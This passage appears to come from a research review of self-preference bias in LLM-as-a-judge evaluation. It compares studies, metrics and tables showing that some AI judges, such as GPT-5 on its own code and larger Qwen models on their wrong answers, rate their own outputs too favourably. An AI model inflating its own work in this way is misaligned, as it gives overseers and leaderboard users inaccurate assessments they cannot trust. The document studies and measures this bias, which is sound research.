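Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept GPT-4 Turbo as the judge of AlpacaEval and made each of 20 models the reference in turn. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 resulting rankings. On average, 61% held the same position in any two rankings.

This is a lot of movement, but a constant bonus for the judge's own text doesn't explain it. In one example from Xu, Ruis and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. A constant bonus works like extra quality, so it would raise GPT-4 Turbo's result in both of its matches and leave no mismatch between them. Something must have varied with the opponent. They point to the order of the answers and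 to the judge's use of different criteria for different pairs.

They also dropped the fixed reference and compared every model with every other, which raised the length-controlled correlation with human votes from 0.950 to 0.964. GPT-4 Turbo was still both the judge and a contestant.

A comparison by Gao and colleagues bears more directly on the tie between judge and reference. They ranked the 18 models once from comparisons between all pairs and once from comparisons with the March 2023 GPT-4 alone. With the single reference, the ranking's correlation with human votes fell by 0.004 on the AlpacaEval prompts and 0.010 on the Arena-Hard ones when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and by 0.041 and 0.035 when Llama 3.1 70B was. If a judge's relation to the reference distorted the ranking, the drop should have been larger for GPT-4 Turbo. With only 18 models, differences this small could be chance,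 but there is no sign here that the relation made the ranking worse.

The largest study of the question is more recent. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, took 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, and had five judges compare every pair of models on every prompt, about 866,000 comparisons in all. They could then ask how well the ranking from a single reference matched the same judge's ranking from all pairs. They report the match as Kendall's τ, which converts into a count of pairs of models that come out in the wrong order:

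pairs in the wrong order = total pairs × (1 − τ) / 2

With 22 models there are 231 pairs. The counts for five of the reference models are:

| Reference model | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 21 | 21 | 23 | 27 | 39 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 12 | 10 | 6 | 19 | 27 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 17 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 18 | 19 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
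| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 5 | 5 | 6 | 19 | 12 |

o3 was the worst reference under every judge, mainly because it is so strong. With DeepSeek-V3 judging, o3 beat all 21 other models on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and prompts that every model loses do little to show which model is better. Very weak references have the opposite problem, with too many prompts that every model wins. If one model beats another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, detecting that difference takes 617 such prompts. With o3 as the reference, getting that many would take 1,372 prompts in total, far more than the benchmark's 750.

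The last two columns are only weak evidence that judges do worse with references from their own company. GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, both OpenAI models, did worse than the other judges when the reference was OpenAI's o3 or o4-mini. But they also did worse with Gemma, which is not an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's o1 was among the best references for both. The closest case to a judge being its own reference is Qwen3 235B judging with Qwen3 235B as the reference, which put 20 pairs in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V3, a judge from another company, got 18 wrong with the same reference, so any harm from the Qwen judge's relation to the reference was small.

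AlpacaEval's reference model, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, looks like a poor choice even when the judge is unrelated to it. When DeepSeek-V3 judged 11 models from that leaderboard, 6 of 55 pairs came out in the wrong order with this reference, but only one did with Mixtral 8x22B, a middling model. A judge that favors its own reference answers would make this worse, because a strong reference would be even harder to beat and fewer prompts would distinguish the contestants.

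These counts can't fully measure family bias because each ranking is compared with the same judge's verdicts on all pairs, so a contestant that the judge overrates will be overrated in both rankings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore also compared each ranking with human votes. The best and worst references differed by 0.16 to 0.30 in τ, depending on the judge. When all pairs were compared, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. The choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge, whether or not the models are related.

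### What else separates a judge from human voters

Human votes are the only outside check in most of these studies, and a judge can disagree with them for reasons other than favoring itself or related models. In a study by Li, Chiang and colleagues, the Arena-Hard-Auto ranking with GPT-4 Turbo as judge had a correlation of 0.932 with the general Chatbot Arena ranking and 0.967 with the ranking from votes on hard prompts only. With style control applied to both the votes and the judge, the correlation reached 0.986. Most of the disagreement went away even though the judge and the models related to it were the same in all three comparisons.

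AlpacaEval's length correction moved one model 20 places, while no model moved more than two places in the GPT and Claude check. Differences in usual length or formatting between two developers' models could easily produce a gap as large as the one Li, Chiang and colleagues found, even if the judge showed no favoritism.

Human graders are also inconsistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed each pair of answers to two graduate students in opposite orders. The two verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of widely varying strength, and for 33.2% when one model had written all the answers. LLM judges also have difficulty with close comparisons. In one of the tests by Gao and colleagues, a judge's agreement with the human ranking dropped by 25 points when they counted only pairs of models with similar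 Chatbot Arena ratings. A modest bonus for the judge's own model family could reverse the order of these pairs, which are also the ones where the human ranking is least certain.

The last difficulty is that nobody outside the companies knows exactly which models are related, because few developers disclose which models wrote their training data. Another company's model may have been trained on GPT-4's answers, in which case a GPT judge may favor it too. Comparing GPT models with that model would then understate family bias. Replacing the judge with a supposedly neutral model could create the same problem, because the new judge may have an undisclosed relationship to one of the contestants.

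## Head-to-head tests of whether judges favor their own answers

A leaderboard ranking combines the effects of a judge's favoritism, formatting preferences, and mistakes. Individual comparisons separate these effects better, because an experimenter knows the source of each answer and can replace one answer while keeping everything else the same. Even so, studies using such comparisons have reached opposite conclusions about which judges favor their own answers, mainly because they compared the judges' votes with different baselines.

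### GPT-4 and its own news summaries

For *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model summarize 1,000 XSUM news articles in one sentence each and 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles in three or four lines of highlights each. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a human, without being told who wrote which. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no preference. In a separate prompt, they asked the model which of the two summaries it had written.

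| Judge | Prefers own (XSUM) | Recognizes own (XSUM) | Prefers own (CNN) | Recognizes own (CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.912 | 0.747 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.582 | 0.535 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.511 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

Llama 2's scores near 0.5 aren't evidence that it judges fairly, because a judge that always picks the first summary would also average 0.5 across both orders. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the summaries swapped places, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 and 25% for GPT-4.

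GPT-4's preference for itself looks large, but GPT-4 was also the strongest of the three models and may have written the best summaries. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for quality, but they offer an indirect argument. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.5 against GPT-4's. Both judges compared the same summaries, so if they agreed about quality, the two numbers would add up to 1. The real sums were above 1, so the judges disagreed, each in its own favor. This doesn't show which judge was wrong or whether authorship affected either one's scores, since each model may write the kind of summary it scores highly.

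The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 to recognize its own summaries, using 500 of the articles. Training on XSUM raised its recognition score on that dataset from 0.535 to 0.896 and its preference for its own summaries from 0.582 to 0.898. The same training also raised its preference on CNN articles, from 0.431 to 0.75. Across many trained versions, the two scores were linearly correlated. Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence, but not proof, that models prefer their own text because they recognize it.

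Another possible explanation is that the recognition and preference prompts are nearly identical, so a fine-tuned model may answer both the same way. The two scores stay close even in models trained for an unrelated task. A GPT-3.5 trained on CNN articles to pick the summary with more vowels scored 0.176 for recognition and 0.171 for preference, probably because it kept choosing by vowel count under both prompts. A model trained to pick out its own summary could likewise keep picking it when asked which one it prefers.

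A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum summary of the work suggested that a judge might favor its own answers without recognizing them, because two runs of the same model tend to agree.

### Deserved and harmful votes

Questions with known solutions remove the doubt about merit. Chen, Wei and colleagues, whose eleven judges mostly deserved the votes they gave themselves, also measured a harmful rate. They took the pairs in which only the opponent was right and asked how often the judge still chose its own answer. Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family the rate rose with size:

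| Judge | Math | Factual questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

Llama models showed a similar rise on factual questions, from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 73.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, but no clear trend on code.

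The 86.2% for Qwen2.5 72B, the largest Qwen model, may be misleading because it is an average that weights seven opponents equally. Against five of them, all fairly weak, the rate was 100%, but those five figures are based on few cases because weak models are seldom right on a problem that Qwen2.5 72B gets wrong. Against the two stronger opponents, GPT-4o and Mistral Small, the rates were 53% and 50%.

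A high harmful rate also lacks a baseline, so it doesn't by itself show that a judge favors its own answers. The problems that a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard, and its wrong answers are probably plausible, so the same judge might have voted for another model's wrong answers to those problems.

### A gold panel for open-ended prompts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, extended the comparison with a gold label to prompts that have no single right answer. Their gold label was the majority vote of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and most of the judges they tested came from other families. They call their measure the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

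DBG = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold panel gives them

They derive it from a version of the bonus model. If the gold panel prefers the judge's answer with probability p, and the judge adds a small bonus b in log-odds to its own answers, then

DBG ≈ the average of p × (1 − p) × b

The bonus a judge gives its own answers affects the verdict most when the two answers are evenly matched, so two judges with the same favoritism can get quite different DBG scores if one faces opponents closer to its own quality.

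On AlpacaEval prompts, with Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent, the DBG score was 41.7% for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1% for Qwen2.5 14B. Qwen2.5 72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, slightly below the panel's 54.5%, although elsewhere the paper reports a positive score of 2.6% for this model. With 500 prompts, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models favor themselves less, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that larger models were more likely to defend their own wrong answers.

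To check the panel itself, human annotators compared only 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. They agreed with the panel on 74.

Closed models were harder to measure because Claude 3.5 Haiku and two others changed their verdict on more than 45% of prompts when the answers swapped positions. With those prompts excluded, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred its own answers 96.6% of the time, while the panel preferred them 88.0% of the time. This comparison is unfair to Claude because excluding those prompts removes the close calls, and the stronger answer will win more of the remaining comparisons.

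### Two kinds of error in one score

Roytburg and colleagues work out an identity that goes a long way toward explaining the contradiction. Let Acc be the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win. Let LSP, for legitimate self-preference, be the average probability of a vote for itself in those comparisons, and let ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, be the same probability in the comparisons it deserves to lose. The judge's overall vote for itself is then

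SP = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP

Subtracting Acc, the vote it deserved, gives

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

A DBG score estimates the credit a judge gave to its own losing answers minus the credit it withheld from its winning ones.

A judge that picks winners by coin toss favors neither side, but its LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, so its measured bias is 0.5 − Acc. It appears to overrate itself by 42 points if its answers deserve to win 8% of the time, and to underrate itself by 30 points if they deserve to win 80% of the time.

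Qwen2.5 0.5B seems to choose between its own answers and other models' answers almost at random. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and gold labels from *Beyond the Surface* and found that it gave its own losing answers 49.8% of the vote. Its DBG score of 41.7% is about what random choice would produce with answers as weak as a half-billion-parameter model's.

The DBG score can also hide favoritism. Qwen2.5 14B gave 24.9% of the vote to its own answers when they should have lost. Suppose its answers should have won half their comparisons, and it withheld 20.7% of the vote from them in that half. Across all comparisons, the first error would add 12.4 points to its answers' share of the vote and the second would subtract 10.3. The net bias would be 2.1 points, the same as its DBG score, whether or not it was more lenient toward its own losing answers than toward other losing answers.

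### Swapping in another model's losing answer

To find out, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's answer that had lost to the same opponent, which is the substitution used to calculate the difference Δs. If several models qualified, they averaged over them.

They applied this to 37,448 evaluation pairs from reproductions of four earlier studies, including the news summaries and both Chen papers. The table below shows votes as percentages, with the votes for substitutes calculated from the published figures by subtraction.

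| Judge | Test | Vote for its own losing answer | Vote for a substitute | Difference | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Math | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Math | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Code | 15.3 | 14.8 | +0.5 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3 | 10.4 | +11.9 | 873 |
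| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 | 324 |
| GPT-4 | CNN summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |

On AlpacaEval, the control reverses the DBG ranking. The three smallest Qwen judges, which had looked the most biased, treated their own losing answers no better than other models'. The larger judges favored their own losing answers by 4.9 points at 7B, 9.2 at 14B and 11.9 at 32B.

Overall, substitutes accounted for 89.6% of measured self-preference, which matches a plain average over 50 combinations of judge and test, excluding the news summaries. In 17 of the 50, the judge gave the substitute at least as much of the vote as its own answer, which counts as a reduction in self-preference of 100% or more. Capping those reductions at 100% lowers the average only to about 85%, so the high average doesn't depend on them. The share was lower than average for Qwen2.5 72B, at about 64%.

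Roytburg and colleagues attribute the part that disappears to the judge's uncertainty. They report that a judge's votes were about as evenly split when its own answer was in the comparison as when a substitute took its place (a correlation of 0.85). But some of that part comes from confident mistakes. When Mistral 7B had the right answer to a math problem and Qwen2.5 72B had a wrong one, the Qwen judge gave its own answer 99.6% of the vote. It gave other models' wrong answers about 95%, so authorship made little difference. The 100% harmful rates against weak opponents in the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues probably have the same explanation.

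### Problems with the substitutes

A difference in quality is at least as likely to explain GPT-4's −17.8 as a bias against its own summaries. The substitutes came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, large models that are mostly newer than GPT-4. The opponents were GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and human writers, and GPT-5 decided who had won. A DeepSeek-V3 summary that "lost" to one by Llama 2 7B may have been a close call or a labeling error, in which case GPT-4 was right to vote for it. The result undercuts the 2024 finding because it shows no sign that GPT-4 favored its own losing summaries, but it can't show that GPT-4 was unbiased.

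For the strongest judges, the mismatch could run the other way. On a question that Qwen2.5 72B gets wrong, many of the available wrong answers come from weaker models, and they may be wrong in more obvious ways. The judge would then prefer its own answer because it was the more convincing mistake. Roytburg and colleagues argue against this by showing that judges and their substitutes won at similar rates overall. They also reran the math, factual and coding tests with stricter choices of substitute. These are the average differences in points, with standard errors in parentheses:

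| Judge | All substitutes | Same final answer as the judge | Two models closest in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | +12.8 (1.7) | +7.9 (2.5) | +7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +11.6 (1.7) | +11.8 (2.4) | +3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.4 (1.8) | +13.5 (2.3) | +2.1 (3.2) |

In the middle column, both wrong answers reach the same result, so the judge that gets 12 can't prefer its own answer just because the other one isn't 12. All three models still prefer their own version, so a shared final answer can't be the whole cause. The last column gives weaker evidence, because with substitutes of similar ability, only Qwen2.5 72B's preference stays about two standard errors above zero. Roytburg and colleagues call the three strategies consistent, which is fair for the direction of the results but less so for their size.

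Strong judges also have the fewest cases because they seldom lose. The +20.0 for Qwen2.5 72B on math is based on only 20 cases. AlpacaEval provides more, but the 1,476 cases for Qwen2.5 0.5B involve one opponent and a benchmark of 805 prompts. Prompts must therefore recur with different substitutes, and a test that treats these repeats as separate cases will overstate the certainty of its result.

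Except for Llama 4 Scout, the judges date from 2024 or earlier.

### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare equally good answers, so that quality can't explain a consistent preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this with 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, including accuracy and depth. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

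Each judge saw its own answer next to an equal one, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. For a baseline, they showed the judge equal pairs of answers from two other models, labeled one answer in each pair the target, and counted how often the judge chose the target both times. The bias is the first rate minus the second. They also checked whether each judge could pick the better of two answers that were at least 2.5 points apart.

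| Judge | Chooses its own answer | Baseline | Bias | Picks the clearly better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.504 | 0.415 | +0.090 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 84% |
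| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51% |

Seventeen of the 20 judges had a statistically significant bias, eight in favor of their own answers and nine against. A judge's ability didn't predict the direction of its bias. Of the 13 judges that picked the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, six favored their own answers by more than 0.08, four were biased against their own answers by more than 0.08, and three were in between.

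Subtracting the baseline corrects for a judge's habit of choosing by position. It does not remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, as Yang and colleagues intend it to. Because the target in a baseline pair is arbitrary, a judge with a firm opinion will pick it about half the time, whatever the judge's taste. The baseline is therefore roughly half the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the order changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's baseline of 0.422 means that it was consistent on about 84% of pairs. Llama 3.2 3B was consistent on about 1%, and its bias of zero reflects a habit of choosing by position. A judge that likes bulleted lists and also writes them will still show a positive bias, even if it ignores who wrote each answer.

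The "equal" label is also imprecise. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed within an equal pair. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers, mostly close cases, into groups of similar quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. Claude's negative score could mean that it scores its own answers harshly, or that GPT-5 and Gemini rate Claude's answers higher than Claude does. The paper's breakdown by type of task doesn't help, because it gives two different values for one Qwen model on text generation, 0.86 and 0.336.

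A test can hold the answer fixed and change the judge, as Awuni and colleagues did for model families. This avoids having to declare any two answers equally good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies the idea to medical questions by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks other judges give it. A judge with unusual preferences would still look biased if it also wrote its answers to suit them.

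### Which judges still favor themselves

After the substitution control, the evidence of self-preference is strongest for the larger Qwen2.5 models. They still showed a significant preference for their own losing answers on factual questions and AlpacaEval prompts, and in some cases on math and code. Qwen3 235B also favored its own answers in the equal-quality test. Gemma models favored their own answers on open-ended prompts in both studies, but the studies tested different Gemma versions and both used model-made labels.

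Llama models show no consistent pattern. Llama 3.3 70B favored its own wrong answers on factual questions and code but not on math, and in the equal-quality test it leaned toward its rivals' answers. With the control applied, there is no evidence that GPT-4 favors its own answers.

The type of question matters too. A significant difference remained for 2 of 11 judges on math, 7 of 11 on factual questions, 7 of 11 on code and 5 of 8 on AlpacaEval. It also remained on both translation and truthfulness for all three judges tested, although for two of them the difference on translation was only about 3 points. No significant difference remained on news summaries, where the first claims of self-preference had looked strong.

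How much this adds to a judge's win rate depends on how often the judge deserves to lose. If Qwen2.5 32B deserves to lose half its AlpacaEval comparisons, a difference of 11.9 points in those comparisons adds about 6 points to its win rate, close to the 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found for family bias. If Qwen2.5 72B deserves to lose only 4% of its math comparisons, a difference of 20 points in those comparisons adds less than 1 point.

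Very little of this evidence covers the models that developers now use as judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent ones, using numerical scores instead of head-to-head votes. GPT-5.5 gave its own work 5.78 out of 7 and other models' work 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and others' 4.35. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the work and the strictness of each judge, and dropped two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. The models chose story elements from a fixed list and wrote no prose, so the study could not detect whether judges favor their own writing style.

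## Tests with rubrics and numerical scores

Self-preference persists when judges grade with rubrics or numerical scores, but its apparent size depends heavily on how researchers count it. These formats might be expected to weaken the bias because the judge can grade each answer separately, whereas in a head-to-head vote it can favor its own answer only by voting against an opponent's.

### Counting false passes

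Pombal and colleagues used twelve models as both judges and contestants: three Gemma 3 models, two Llama 4 models, three Qwen3 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Each judge graded every contestant's output, including its own, one yes-or-no criterion at a time.

Their measure looks only at criteria that an output fails. The false-pass rate is the share of these that the judge wrongly marks as met, and the measure compares two such rates:

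self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own output / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' output

Suppose a judge's own output fails 50 criteria and the judge wrongly marks 10 of them as passed, a rate of 20%. It does the same for 10 of the 100 criteria that model A fails (10%) and 12 of the 200 that model B fails (6%). The average rate for these two unrelated models is 8%, so the ratio is 20 / 8 = 2.5. The average excludes models from the judge's own family, which have a separate family ratio.

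A judge that tosses a coin passes half of the outputs that should fail, whoever wrote them, so its ratio is 1. The ratio improves on the DBG score, which made a nearly random judge look heavily biased. But it doesn't count good outputs that the judge wrongly rejects. A judge that wrongly rejected its rivals' good outputs more often than its own would still get a ratio of 1 if it wrongly passed bad outputs from both at the same rate.

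### Criteria that a program can check

IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1 on it, most of them only slightly, and the excess was statistically significant for just two, Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen3 235B (1.30). GPT-5 had a higher ratio, 1.47, but it failed only 32 criteria and wrongly passed 7 of them, so the confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

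The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Pombal and colleagues turned 5,685 hidden unit tests from 177 problems into criteria, so the judge had to say whether a program would pass each test. The last column of the table below, calculated from their counts, shows how many more of its own failed tests a judge marked as passed than its rate for unrelated models would predict.

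| Judge | Accuracy | False passes, own code | False passes, unrelated code | Ratio | Extra false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 122 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 292 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 111 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 24 |
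| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so large mainly because it almost never passes anyone else's broken code. It also writes little broken code, so its 122 extra passes would raise its score by only about 2 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a ratio less than a tenth as large but nearly the same number of extra passes. Maverick's ratio is only 1.3, but its 416 extra passes would add about 7 points. The last column is a better guide than the ratio to how far a leaderboard is off, though both leave out correct code that the judge rejected.

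The same arithmetic can make a judge look worse as it becomes more accurate. When Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92% and its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. That could mean the extra reasoning helped the model catch other models' failures more often than its own.

The confidence interval for GPT-5's ratio on code, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow. It assumes failed tests are independent, but there are about 32 tests per problem, and one bad program can fail all of them. GPT-5's 337 failures could come from just over ten problems.

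### Failures that are hard to judge

A strong model's mistakes may simply be harder to spot. GPT-OSS 120B's results hint at this, since its family ratio implies that it wrongly passed about 30% of GPT-5's failures and 20% of its own.

To test this explanation, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. About 65% of GPT-5's failures were in programs that the judges graded with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. So GPT-5's failures were indeed harder. If that were the whole explanation, the ratio should fall to about 1 among programs of similar difficulty:

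| Judge | All programs | 50–60% accuracy | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Difficulty explains part of GPT-5's ratio, which is lower within every difficulty group than overall but still far above 1 in three of them. In the easiest group, GPT-5 caught all of its roughly 70 failures. GPT-OSS 120B's ratio moves the other way and is statistically indistinguishable from 1 in the 50–60% and 60–70% groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio is small but fairly steady. Pombal and colleagues conclude that self-preference persists beyond what the contestants' ability explains, which fits the results for GPT-5 and Claude better than those for GPT-OSS 120B.

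These groups reflect how hard the tests are for the average judge, but the difficulty for GPT-5 is what matters. GPT-5's own failures are all on tests that its code didn't satisfy, whereas most of the other models' failures are on tests that GPT-5's code did satisfy. A more direct control keeps only the tests that both GPT-5 and one other model failed. On those, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen3 235B's. The intervals are wide (3.1 to 12.8 and 6.5 to 39.0), but both are well above 1.

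GPT-5 also seems to favor GPT-OSS 120B, but it is unclear by how much. GPT-5's family ratio of 11.9 implies that it wrongly passed about 22% of GPT-OSS 120B's failures, while the one-to-one comparison in the same paper implies about 7%. Both figures are well above the 1.9% for unrelated models.

### Medical answers and the panel behind them

For HealthBench, the test of medical chat assistants, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of a panel of five models as the gold label: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B, GPT-OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each judge and contestant, they subtracted the panel's score from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all twelve contestants. The second subtraction removes the judge's general leniency, so the result is the number of points, out of 100, by which the judge favors that contestant.

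| Contestant | Points from itself | Range of points from unrelated judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +10.9 | −2.1 to +4.9 |
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | −12.5 to +1.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.6 | −1.7 to +6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.2 | −1.2 to +7.1 |

Several unrelated judges gave Scout more than the 2.6 points it gave itself, so its score doesn't show self-preference. The two Llama judges' false-pass ratios, 0.80 for Scout and 0.71 for Maverick, also show that both were stricter with their own answers than with other models'.

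Some of Gemma 3 4B's bonus probably comes from poor judging. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones gives all contestants similar scores, which helps the weak ones. Four unrelated Llama and Qwen judges also gave Gemma 3 4B bonuses of between 3 and 5 points. But poor judging can't explain how Gemma 3 4B scored related models. It gave Gemma 3 27B a bonus of 5.8 points and Qwen3 235B, a model of about the same quality, a penalty of 5.3.

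GPT-5's bonus for itself is easier to interpret because the two Claude judges agreed with the panel about as often as GPT-5 did. They gave GPT-5 bonuses of 1.0 and 1.9 points, while GPT-5 gave itself 4.6, about 3 points more. That difference could still change the order of closely matched models.

The panel may hide some of the bias because it includes a member of every judge's family. When the other four members split evenly, the fifth member's vote becomes the gold label, so that model can't be wrong as a judge. Pombal and colleagues recalculated the ratios with each judge's family removed from the panel. GPT-OSS 120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67, while the others barely changed.

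The panel could also exaggerate the bias. On HealthBench's own test of judges, GPT-5 scored 0.64, and the four panel members with published results scored between 0.61 and 0.68. GPT-5 also wrote the best answers in the study, and it may be right when it disagrees with the panel about one of them.

### The most exposed criteria and formats

Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to about 212,000 HealthBench verdicts to find which criteria most increase judges' tendency to overrate their own outputs. Compared with criteria that had no theme, criteria about communication multiplied the odds that a judge would overrate an output by a further 6.5 when the output was its own. The corresponding factors were 2.2 for emergency referrals, 2.1 for global health and 1.5 for complex responses. The estimate for communication is very rough, with an interval from 1.1 to 38.

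Self-preference did not consistently increase as criteria became more subjective. HealthBench also labels each criterion by the kind of quality it tests, and "communication quality" criteria showed no more self-preference than accuracy criteria. Criteria that describe a fault, such as being overly verbose, had a small effect (a factor of 1.08).

Longer outputs are another weak point. When the researchers divided each judge's own programs into four groups by length, the overall ratio was 0.9 for the shortest group and 5.3 for the longest. On HealthBench, the ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10.

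The grading format also affects self-preference. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues had the nine open-weight judges grade the same outputs in several ways, with the same information about the criteria each time. Self-preference was clearly worst in head-to-head comparisons. Rubrics did about as well as a single numerical score, and checking criteria one at a time produced slightly more bias than checking them all at once. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison makes it easier for a judge to identify its own output. Yang and colleagues found that splitting the verdict in head-to-head grading into separate qualities reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%.

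The comparison of formats leaves out GPT-5 and the Claude models because of cost. It also covers only IFEval, so the result may not hold for code or medical answers. A developer who switches from votes to rubrics can expect less bias on simple instructions, but GPT-5's treatment of its own code shows that a rubric does not guarantee this.

### Numerical scores checked against human ratings

Human ratings make it possible to separate a judge's self-bias from its general leniency and from the quality of its answers. *Play Favorites* does this with a regression:

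judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j × human score + γ_j × own + λ_F × relative + η_d + error

δ_j is the leniency of judge j, and β_j is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The variable "own" is 1 when the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the judge's self-bias. The variable "relative" is 1 when another model in the judge's family F wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so λ_F is the family bias. The constant α applies to every score, and η_d adjusts for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness or conciseness.

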